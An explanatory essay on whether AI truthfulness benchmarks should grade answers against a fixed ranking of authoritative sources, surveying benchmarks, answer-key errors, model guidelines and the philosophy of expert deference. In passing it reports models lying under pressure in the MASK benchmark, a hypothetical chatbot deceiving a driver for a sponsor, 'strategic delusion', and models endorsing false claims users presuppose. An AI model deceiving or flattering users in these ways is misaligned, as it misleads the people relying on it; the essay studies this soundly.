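# Should truthfulness evaluations of AI defer to a fixed ranking of authoritative sources?

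## What would it mean to grade truthfulness by a ranked list of sources?

Truthfulness evaluations measure how much of what an AI system states is true. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer fluently on almost any subject even when they are wrong. Developers use the results to compare models and to train better ones. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards on what AI systems may state, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) foresaw that evaluations could also be used to certify a system before its release and to judge complaints about it afterwards.

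Any such test needs an answer key, meaning the verdicts against which graders score a model's statements. If the question is a sum, any grader can check the key by redoing the arithmetic. But *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025), a standard set of test questions about lying, also lists as true that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Graders can't count the poor themselves, so somebody had to look the figure up and trust whoever published it. Most questions about medicine, law, history and consumer products also require trusting a source.

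When sources disagree, a grader needs a rule for choosing between them. One such rule is to rank the sources in advance and always follow the highest-ranked one. The ranking might put official bodies first, then systematic reviews (studies that gather and assess all the research on one question), then newspapers. Anyone who applies the ranking will arrive at the same answer key. But if the top-ranked source is wrong, the test marks the true answer as false and rewards models for repeating the error.

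### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

Evans and colleagues define three properties, each linking two of the following: what a system states, what it believes, and what is true.

- A system is **truthful** if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true.
- It is **undeluded** if, for every S, it believes S only if S is true.
- It is **honest** if, for every S, it states S only if it believes S.

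An AI system is truthful if it is honest, meaning it states only what it believes, and free from delusion, meaning its beliefs are true. Honesty alone isn't enough, because an honest system can be wrong about a great deal. For example, a chatbot trained on texts written before a flood closed a town's only bridge may honestly tell a driver that the bridge is still open. A dishonest system can also say something true by luck, as when the same chatbot, still believing the bridge is open, says it is closed to send the driver past a sponsor's café. Such luck won't hold over thousands of statements, so a fully truthful system is, as Evans and colleagues put it, almost guaranteed to be honest.

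In practice, truthfulness is a matter of degree. Nobody makes many statements without an error, and Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. Under their definition, a truthful system may still mislead by choosing which truths to mention. A system that never answers anything also counts as truthful, so a useful test has to reward both answering and being right.

Ren and colleagues use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. They first put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement. Then they asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms and added two indirect yes-or-no questions. They counted the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers. Across 27 models, accuracy (the match between belief and fact) rose with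 the computing power used in training, with a rank correlation of 0.87, while honesty tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.60. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

The honesty half of that test compares a model's statements with its own beliefs, so the score would be the same even if every official statistic were false. Somebody has to decide what the facts are only when graders check a belief or a statement against them, and a ranking of sources can help only at that step. Ren and colleagues kept that step easy by leaving out questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated.

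Grading honesty alone would avoid the problem, but a model's beliefs are hard to read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers lack insight into what a model takes to be true. Evans and colleagues add that if training rewards a model both for honesty and for stating some convenient falsehood, the model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion, and a test of honesty cannot detect it.

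The field does not use the word "truthful" consistently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's public account of how its model Claude should behave, applies it to a model that "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", which is close to what Evans and colleagues call honest. A model could fit that description perfectly and still score badly against an answer key.

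### Who fills in the answer key

Evans and colleagues use the term "ground-truth process" for the procedure for determining whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. The procedure has to account for how confidently the system spoke and how close it came to the truth. For example, "around 2pm" is a fair description of ten past two. They treat negligence as a separate judgment, which depends on whether an AI system of the day could have recognised that the statement was likely to be false. If a chatbot says a bridge is open when it closed an hour ago, and no report of the closure has appeared, the answer is false but not negligent. The people who establish ground truth may use everything known about the case, including information that came out later.

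For an ordinary benchmark, the ground-truth process is just how the evaluators decide what goes into the answer key. They might convene experts, take a vote among paid annotators, have another model search the web, or consult a ranked list. Evans and colleagues discuss several institutional designs and write that "every mechanism we can specify would make errors."

Errors in the answer key lower the score of a truthful model. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on four. A model that always answers truthfully scores 96, while a model that repeats whatever the key's source says scores 100. The test measures agreement with the key, which matches truthfulness only where the key is correct. If developers also train a model on the score, they teach it the four errors.

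There are two kinds of ranking, which people easily confuse. A source hierarchy ranks publishers or institutions by how reliable the evaluator presumes them to be. An evidence hierarchy, a tool from medicine, ranks methods of study by how free from bias they are presumed to be. Randomised trials, which assign treatments by lot, usually rank above studies that only observe patients. The two hierarchies can conflict. If a health ministry bases a recommendation on a handful of case reports, and an obscure journal publishes a large randomised trial that contradicts it, the ministry ranks higher by source but lower by evidence. A list that places official bodies above systematic reviews mixes the two hierarchies, because an official body is a kind of institution and a systematic review is a method of study.

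A ranking of sources needs a rule for applying it. The rule considered here is strict priority, under which the evaluator accepts the answer from the highest-ranked source that has one, however many lower-ranked sources contradict it. Dictionaries order words in the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow.

A ranking of the sources whose factual claims a model accepts differs from a ranking of the parties whose instructions it follows. The Chain of Command in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is the second kind, and it settles conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Philosophers make the same distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, between theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons for belief, and practical authorities, whose directives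 are reasons for action.

### Filter, tie-breaker or weights

Suppose evaluators want to include a question about whether a certain pipe coating corrodes copper. In this fictional case, one government agency has published that it does, five trade journals have published that it doesn't, and nothing shows who is right. The answer the evaluators put in the key depends on which of three ways they use their ranking of sources.

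The evaluators can use the list as a filter, ignoring every source below a cutoff. If the cutoff falls between the agency and the journals, only the agency remains, the answer in the key is yes, and the evaluators never learn that anyone disagreed. If it falls below the journals, all six sources pass, and the evaluators need another rule to settle the disagreement. A high cutoff also removes any question on which the agency has published nothing, so the test covers only matters that official bodies have taken up.

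As a tie-breaker, the ranking stays in the drawer until sources conflict. Here they do, the evaluators consult the list, and under the strict priority rule the key again reads yes. The difference from the filter appears when the agency is silent: the five journals then agree with one another, no conflict arises, and their answer of no goes into the key. (Someone might reserve the word "tie" for an even split, three sources against three. On that reading five against one is no tie, and the majority would win. The broader sense, in which any conflict triggers the ranking, is the one that matters for fixed deference.)

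A weighted rule instead gives each source a number of votes according to its rank, and the answer with more votes wins. If the agency supports yes with *w* votes and five journals support no with one vote each, the answer key is yes when *w* is greater than five and no when it is less. With six votes the agency wins, but a sixth opposing journal would produce a tie and a seventh would change the answer to no. Weighting becomes the strict priority rule when the agency has more votes than any possible number of journals could match.

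| Published answers | Filter (agency only) | Tie-breaker (agency first) | Weights (agency 3, journal 1) | Weights (agency 6, journal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency yes, five journals no | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency silent, five journals no | No verdict | No | No | No |
| Agency yes, twenty journals no | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last row of the table separates fixed deference from the other methods. With the filter or the tie-breaker, the agency's answer stands however many journals contradict it, so the evaluators could reach their verdict without reading the journals. With weights, the agency's answer counts for more than a journal's, but enough contrary sources can outweigh it. How much more it should count depends on how often each source is right and on whether the journals tested the coating separately or copied one another.

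Recent work on grading AI systems that search the web includes methods similar to all three uses, though few of them are strict. *JADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating answers to professional tasks, sorts websites into four tiers by reputation and institutional authority and gives each tier a score. It then takes a weighted average of the scores of an answer's references, counting the first reference fully, the second at one half, the third at one third and so on. *JADE* therefore uses a ranking as weights, but the result measures the quality of the references and doesn't determine which of two conflicting references is correct.

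*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) comes closest to using source authority as a tie-breaker. Its judge checks an answer and its citations in six layers, and considers authority only in the sixth, and only if the sources disagree and the answer acknowledges the disagreement. Even then, the judge considers authority together with how recent and internally consistent the sources are, and does not follow a fixed ranking.

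Other evaluations don't rank sources. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, the verifier favours official, primary or secondary sources only when the task specifies that preference. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle contradictory evidence, treats every document alike. The paper calls this a limitation, because a contradiction from a conspiracy website counts the same as one from a reference work, and it names weighting and filtering as natural remedies. It also reports a small trial in which a model assessed the trustworthiness of documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a gain too small to favour either remedy.

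The evaluators' choice among these uses can change a model's grade even when its answer and the chemistry stay the same. Suppose a model tells a plumber, without qualification, that the coating does not corrode copper. That answer would be graded false if the evaluators filtered out the journals or resolved the conflict by rank, but true if they gave the agency three votes.

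## How do current tests and model guidelines decide what counts as true?

The best-known tests of truthfulness don't use a ranked list of sources. They usually rely on one reference, most often Wikipedia, or include only questions on which sources agree. Either choice determines in advance which sources count, and people who quote the scores seldom mention it. AI companies publish guidelines that direct their models to follow the evidence, and Anthropic's apply even when official bodies disagree. A model that follows its developer's guidelines can therefore lose points on these tests.

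### A written standard, an encyclopedia and a search engine

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the oldest of these tests still in use. Its 817 questions cover categories such as health, law and finance, and some people answer them wrongly because of popular misconceptions. A claim counts as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", so the claim that Libras have friendly personalities is false, even if astrologers believe it. Lin, Hilton and Evans compare this standard to the one for scientific articles or Wikipedia.

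A standard like that doesn't determine the answer to any particular question, so the three researchers wrote sets of true and false reference answers for each one and attached a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. They graded the models' answers themselves. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false. Because "No comment" would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, they scored informativeness separately.

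Lin and colleagues also checked their answer key. One outside researcher saw 100 of the questions, each with a true and a false reference answer, and disagreed with the key on 7%. Another answered 250 questions with internet access, at a suggested two minutes each, and the team marked 6% of those answers false. Lin and colleagues suspected that the outsiders had made some of the mistakes because they had too little time. They may be right, but the benchmark's human score of 94% comes from the second outsider, so it measures how often one person with internet access agreed with three authors. The difference between agreement and truth mattered little when the best model, a version of GPT-3, scored 58%, 36 points lower, but it matters a good deal for a model that scores in the nineties.

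Longer answers called for another method, because a one-page biography contains dozens of claims that nobody has listed in advance. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split model-written biographies into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts. They argued that a fact should count as supported or unsupported relative to a source that users consider reliable, and did not present the score as a measure of truth in general. A true fact missing from Wikipedia therefore lowers the score as much as an invented one does. Wikipedia's editors also follow their own sourcing rules, so the score reflects their preferences among sources.

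*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a search engine instead of an encyclopedia. In its method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a language model splits an answer into facts, sends Google several queries about each and judges whether the results support it. SAFE has no list of preferred websites, so the sources it relies on depend on how Google orders the results and how the model weighs them.

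SAFE agreed with human annotators' existing labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. This is decent evidence that a model with a search engine judged better than paid annotators, but it relies on a third way of deciding what is true, the researchers' own judgment of those 100 cases.

### Short questions with one answer

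Late in 2024, OpenAI narrowed the task to short questions with a single answer each. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. OpenAI chose short questions because they are much easier to grade, but left open whether a model that does well on them also gets its facts right in long answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark for invented answers, each SimpleQA question must have one answer that is supported by evidence and does not change over time. The question must also be hard for leading models and answerable as of 2023.

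OpenAI kept a question in the test only if two trainers agreed on the answer. The first trainer wrote the question and an answer, and linked to a web page that supported it. The second answered without seeing the first one's answer. To check the answer key, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the key on 94.4%. OpenAI attributed about half of the mismatches to problems with the questions, such as websites that contradict one another, and so estimated that about 3% of the test is faulty.

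Wikipedia was among the sources for roughly 3,500 of the questions. Two trainers who agree may well have read the same article, so their agreement protects better against a misreading than against an error in the article.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that SimpleQA quickly became an industry standard, but also identifies wrong answers in SimpleQA's answer key and a skewed mix of topics and question formats. The newer benchmark keeps 1,000 of the questions, some of them rewritten, and models answer them from memory, without tools.

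Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is a broader suite that includes FACTS Parametric, a test of remembered knowledge. FACTS Parametric accepts a question only if Wikipedia explicitly supports the answer. It uses Wikipedia mainly because models have very likely trained on it, not because it is reliable. A wrong answer therefore points to a failure of recall rather than a gap in the training data. This makes Wikipedia a sensible standard for testing memory but a weaker one for testing truth, because a model tends to repeat what it has read whether or not it is correct.

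The facts in FACTS Parametric are also either static, like the capital of France, or tied to a date, like the US president in 1995, so the questions don't require a rule for ranking sources. SimpleQA and its successors leave out disputed questions, which keeps their answer keys fairly clean but means we can learn little from their scores about how a model behaves when sources disagree.

### When the reference is silent

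Work from 2026 has returned to longer texts, where a reference often doesn't cover a claim. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. They checked a sample of individual claims against Wikipedia and a curated set of web sources, and labeled each one supported, refuted or insufficient. On a random sample, 68.4% of the claims were supported and 30.5% were insufficient, which leaves about 1% refuted.

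An evaluator would report that 68% of the models' claims are true if claims the sources don't settle count against the models, and about 98% if those claims are excluded. The same articles therefore look unreliable or nearly flawless depending on the scoring rule. Saeed and Razniewski can't tell whether the unsettled claims are obscure knowledge or plausible invention. *FActScore* counts such claims against the model, while the short-question tests avoid the problem by including only questions with documented answers.

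*Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a penalty for leaving things out. The evaluator chooses a knowledge source, which may be a dataset's own references, Wikipedia or a search engine, and retrieves the documents that best match the question. A language model then turns them into a list of short factual statements, and a further step scores each statement by importance. Statements are listed because a retrieved document contains them, so a model could lose credit for failing to repeat a prominent falsehood in those documents.

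### Agreement with trusted publishers as the goal

In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google (2023) study the disputed questions that other tests avoid. They contrast asking for the capital of Germany with asking whether COVID-19 leaked from a lab. For questions of the second kind, where "the pursuit of absolute truth is not practical or even possible", they propose measuring how far a model agrees with trusted publishers, which they call trusted source alignment.

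Trusted source alignment is a form of faithfulness, which means consistency with a given set of documents, whatever they contain. A model that summarises a bogus recipe for a cow egg omelette is faithful if it keeps all the steps. Here, the documents come from publishers whom the evaluator trusts. Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that these publishers sometimes err, so an aligned answer can be untruthful. Their diagram shows a small part of alignment lying outside truthfulness, but they don't estimate how large that part is.

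The FactCheckQA dataset contains 20,871 English claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, most of them between 2020 and 2023. Publishers qualified only if they were verified signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, which involves a yearly assessment of their non-partisanship and their openness about sources, funding and methods. In terms of the pipe-coating example, this requirement is a filter, with one network's certificate as the cutoff.

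Simple text rules turn the fact-checkers' wording into labels, so a verdict that contains "false" or "scam", for instance, becomes "false". The rules labeled 12,515 claims false and 1,710 true. Another 6,646 fit neither label, including half-truths, satire and statements that used to be true. The main test uses only the 14,225 claims labeled true or false.

One of these claims is that scribbling on bank notes makes them invalid. NewsMeter, an Indian fact-checker, rated it false in an article whose headline refers to the position of the RBI, India's central bank. A model therefore scores a point by agreeing with a fact-checker that was certified by a network and that relied on the central bank. The central bank's statement is about the best evidence there is on whether a bank note is still valid, but an official statement about a drug's side effects would be one more report that could be wrong.

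Each prompt gives the date and country of the fact-check, then the question "Is it true that" followed by the claim, and an instruction to answer with one word, yes or no. The date matters because the truth of some claims changes over time. "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 and false in 2023. The researchers discard any reply they cannot read as yes or no.

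False claims outnumber true ones by about seven to one, so a model that always answered no would agree with the fact-checkers 88% of the time. To close that loophole, Bashlovkina and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true-rated claims accepted + share of false-rated claims rejected)

A model that always answers no scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing. The tests covered three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model of the time.

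| PaLM-2 size | True-rated claims accepted | False-rated claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 0.51 |
| S | 67% | 77% | 0.72 |
| L | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |

The smallest model answered no to nearly everything. The larger models scored higher because they accepted many more of the claims that fact-checkers had rated true, although the rejection rate for claims rated false fell from 96% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest. The rise to 0.80 therefore means that larger models were better at telling the two groups apart, even though they accepted more false-rated claims.

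Judging by the rates in the table, the largest model agreed with the fact-checkers on about 78% of the claims and disagreed on some 3,200. Some of those disagreements are the model's mistakes and some may be the fact-checkers', but the score counts them all as the model's errors. When the model and a fact-checker make the same mistake, the score counts the model's answer as correct.

A model's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the publishers by up to the publishers' error rate. If the publishers are wrong on 2% of the claims, a model that agrees with them on 78% is right on between 76% and 80%. If they are wrong on 20%, the range is 58% to 98%. Evaluators can't estimate the publishers' error rate from the protocol, because its only evidence about the claims is their verdicts.

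Fact-checkers pick claims they can verify, many of them plain hoaxes, so *e* is probably small across the whole dataset. It is likely to be largest for open disputes like the one over the lab, which are the reason for measuring trusted source alignment.

The score also depends on how the question is worded. Bashlovkina and colleagues tried several wordings on the middle-sized model. With a sceptical opening ("I saw something today that claimed…"), it rejected 44% of the true-rated claims, up from 33% with the neutral question. When they asked it to explain why a claim was true, or to write an article on it, it accepted more than 80% of the false-rated ones.

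This happens even when the model can recall the correct answer. The researchers ran the same prompts on 190 countries whose capitals the model could name reliably, and when they asked it to explain why some other city was the capital, it usually did. It could explain why Munich was the capital of Germany, for example, even though it could correctly name Berlin. A high score on the neutral question therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stick to the publishers' verdict, or to facts it can otherwise recall, when a user assumes something else.

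PaLM-2 is long out of date, so its numbers are only of historical interest. The definition still matters because it makes agreement with approved publishers the goal of the test, while other tests use that agreement as a stand-in for truth. Bashlovkina and colleagues list their reliance on a single certifying organisation as a limitation and would prefer a consensus among publishers.

### What auditors found in the answer keys

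MMLU was for years the exam that developers quoted most often. Students collected its multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, from free online material such as practice exams. Its answer key consists largely of the answers that came with the questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject. The experts classified the faults as unclear wording, no correct option, several correct options or a wrong answer in the key.

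"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In its virology sample, 57% did. The re-annotated set, MMLU-Redux, lets developers score models on only the questions without errors. Saeed and Razniewski report that the leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, so the remaining gap to a perfect score is about as large as the share of faulty questions.

Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025 because exams like MMLU had become too easy. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI asked specialists for extremely hard questions, each with an answer and a rationale, and had other experts review them. Reviewers did not have to fully verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes.

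FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An AI agent checked the answers and rationales against the literature, and human experts reviewed a sample of its results. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. About half of the answers held up, and the rest depended on assumptions or opinion.

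One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key listed oganesson. That answer is hard to defend because theorists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid, not a noble gas. Physicists have also only ever made a few atoms of it, which decay within milliseconds, so it hardly counts as part of the Earth's matter.

The way the exam's questions were chosen helps explain such a high rate. The exam included a question only if leading models failed it, and a model also fails if it gives the true answer but the answer key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that knows the answer to 80% of questions will fail 190 of the 950 with correct keys, plus nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys. The exam then keeps about 240 questions, and 21% of them have a wrong key, up from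 5% of those submitted. If the model knows 95% of the answers, about half of the questions kept have a wrong key.

Lin and colleagues filtered 437 of TruthfulQA's questions against GPT-3 in a similar way. GPT-3 got so many sound questions wrong that the filter cannot have concentrated the flawed ones nearly as much. The problem gets worse as models improve, so designers who select questions that the best current models fail should expect to select flawed questions of their own making too.

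An audit also needs a way to decide which answers are correct. FutureHouse used peer-reviewed papers as its standard, which ranks the published literature above the specialist who wrote the question. The exam's organisers later did their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two reviews used different samples and criteria, so both figures could be right. Even the lower figure is several times the gap that often separates rival models on a leaderboard.

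### What developers and governments ask for

Written guidelines for models are less strict about sources than answer keys are. Anthropic goes furthest in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, asking the model to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true.

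A health agency's considered position is evidence, and often the best a model has, so this norm does not require models to distrust official bodies. But it is incompatible with a strict priority rule, under which the agency's position would end the inquiry.

OpenAI has given more guidance on sources. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* told the model to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". Where several views exist, the model was to give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but if they conflict, as when most institutions hold a view that recent trials contradict, this instruction could favor either view.

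The current edition of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, and that it has reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This summary concerns the model's own knowledge, so it is closer to honesty than to truthfulness as measured against an answer key.

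The new edition also keeps objectivity as the default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses they would like to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of evaluations that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, whose subjects include honesty and factuality. A high score shows that a model behaves as OpenAI intends, but it doesn't show that the model's factual statements are correct.

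A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". To be truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

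The order doesn't name reliable sources or prescribe a test, so much depends on the officials who apply it. They work for a government whose own agencies would rank near the top of most source hierarchies. If an agency's statistics were wrong and a model contradicted them, the model would meet the order's standard of truth-seeking, but officials of the same government would decide whether it did.

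### How following the evidence can cost points

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and its answer key records a health agency's positions. The agency is right on 90 of them, and the evidence clearly supports it. For each of the other ten, newer evidence makes it 70% likely that the agency is wrong. One model follows the evidence, as it should under Anthropic's constitution, and another repeats the agency's positions.

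The first model contradicts the agency on ten questions and is expected to be right on seven of them, which would give it 97 true answers but a score of 90. The second would give 93 true answers but score 100, so the test would rank the less truthful model higher.

Hedging doesn't solve the first model's problem. The FactCheckQA protocol excludes replies that are neither yes nor no. SimpleQA grades unattempted questions separately, so a model that doesn't attempt a question avoids a wrong answer but gets no credit. A test could instead let models state probabilities and penalize them by the squared distance from the answer key, so that a perfect answer gets a penalty of 0 and a fully confident wrong one gets 1. On each of the ten disputed questions, the first model would give the agency's position a probability of 30% and get a penalty of 0.49, while a model that repeated the agency's position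 with full confidence would get no penalty.

The loss would be small on SimpleQA or FACTS Parametric, because their designers picked questions on which the evidence and the reference answer hardly ever disagree. It would be larger on a test of disputed claims, such as FactCheckQA.

The agency's defenders can fairly reply that models may be poor judges of evidence. Suppose the first model believes the agency is probably wrong on those ten questions, but the model is right on only three of them. Then it gives 93 true answers and the model that repeats the agency gives 97, so the test has ranked them correctly. The evaluator still sees scores of 90 and 100.

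## What speaks for deferring to a fixed ranking?

Evaluators who write an answer key usually know less about each question than the experts whose work they consult. A test might cover virology, tax law and medieval history, subjects well outside anything the evaluators have studied, and if they weigh the evidence themselves, they will sometimes weigh it badly. Philosophers have long argued about how far people in this position should defer to experts, and the strongest argument for complete deference applies almost directly to answer keys. A fixed ranking also makes graders more consistent and is hard to distort with large numbers of low-quality sources.

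### Why evaluators depend on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argued that people can rationally believe things without evidence of their own. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study of it. According to Hardwig, their belief is still reasonable if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Five groups then searched millions of pictures to find and measure 47 events. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. Since even the physicists have to take so much on trust, a benchmark writer is unlikely to be able to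 check it.

A layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good. Hardwig concludes that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they recognise as an expert, unless they have grounds to suspect that person of bias, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. When experts disagree, laypeople can follow the best of them if they have a way to rank them. This is close to the strict priority rule. When the best experts disagree, following them gives no answer, and Hardwig would have laypeople suspend judgment if they can.

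But how should a layperson rank experts? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts who contradict each other:

- The experts' arguments. Novices can rarely judge the premises, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Assessments by third parties, including degrees and professional accreditation.
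- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
- Track records. Novices can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in the year 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the right town can see whether it happens.

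A fixed ranking mostly reflects sources' credentials and track records, which evaluators can collect before they see any questions. Sources' interests are harder to assess in advance because they can vary by topic. For example, a ministry may be neutral about cancer drugs but not about its own budget. A fixed ranking leaves out the quality of the arguments and the balance of expert opinion, because these differ from question to question. Its defenders therefore need a reason to think that evaluators do better when they ignore these two factors.

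### The argument for replacing one's own judgment

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a reason to defer in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them, which philosophers call preemption. She compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it, without weighing the risk of a fine or the need to hurry.

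The authority's belief also has this force whatever its content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the layperson would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Graders who apply the strict priority rule likewise record whatever the top source states.

Zagzebski's main argument comes from Joseph Raz, who made it about political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the Track Record Argument and then attacks it. Suppose an evaluator working alone would answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a health agency would answer 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The argument then runs as follows:

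1. Where the evaluator and the agency agree, it makes no difference whom the evaluator follows.
2. They can expect to disagree on 34 questions. The agency is right on 27 of these and the evaluator on seven.
3. The evaluator has no further information about which seven. An evaluator who overrules the agency therefore has a 7 in 34 chance of being right, or about 21%.
4. Each such decision lowers the expected score. An evaluator who overrules the agency in half of the disagreements can expect 80 correct answers, and one who always does so gets 70. Only an evaluator who never overrules the agency reaches 90.

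The exact numbers depend on assuming independence, but even without that assumption, whoever is right more often overall on yes-or-no questions must also be right in more of the disagreements.

Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are otherwise random. Like the evaluator in the example, they do worse because they depart from the best available rule without knowing when it will be wrong.

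### Lackey's objections and the replies

Lackey proposes following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong, which could do better than complete deference. If the evaluator is certain that the agency is wrong in five of the 34 disagreements and is right about four of those, the score rises from 90 to 93. In general, overruling the agency raises the score if the evaluator is right more than half the time when overruling it.

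Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty may come from ignorance of the subject. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the Monty Hall puzzle as an example of a truth that seems absurd to most people. A game show player picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let the player switch to the remaining one. About 85% of people decline because the two doors seem equally likely to hide the car, but switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Graders who trusted their own certainty over the mathematicians would put the wrong answer in the answer key.

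The dispute depends on how often graders are right when they feel sure that an authority is wrong. Test organisers could measure this by having graders record their objections and later checking them against new evidence. Without such figures, Hexsel and Grundmann have the stronger argument on technical questions, where graders have little to go on besides a feeling. Their argument is weaker for misprints and arithmetic errors, which any careful grader can spot.

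Lackey also points out that evaluators could match the agency's score without setting their other evidence aside, by giving the agency so much weight that it always outweighs the rest. Hexsel objects that any other evidence with some weight would still move a layperson's confidence slightly away from the expert's. That matters if the key contains probabilities, but if it contains only yes or no, Lackey is right that deferring and weighing produce the same key.

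The two methods do leave evaluators with different knowledge. Lackey warns that people who have relied on one authority will have missed a great deal of evidence and may have little left if they come to reject that authority. If evaluators discover that their top source has been careless for years and they never read the others, they will have to research every affected question from scratch. With a record of what each source stated, they could repair much of the answer key in an afternoon.

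Complete deference is harder to defend when a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski answers that the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only decide to do so by comparing the advice with other knowledge about pills, which amounts to weighing evidence.

Grundmann, who defends preemption, agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails and offers a narrower version of the view. An expert's judgment replaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's own field. Even then, it does so only if the layperson has no reason to think that

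- the layperson has evidence from the field that the expert hasn't considered,
- the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or
- equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

The patient can still refuse the pills, because anyone living among other patients would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them. Grundmann calls this social evidence and gives it considerable weight. If most experts reject one expert's view, a layperson has good reason to reject it too. If 1,000 laypeople, each only slightly better than chance, all independently reached the same answer to a calculation, they would outweigh even an expert who is right 90% of the time.

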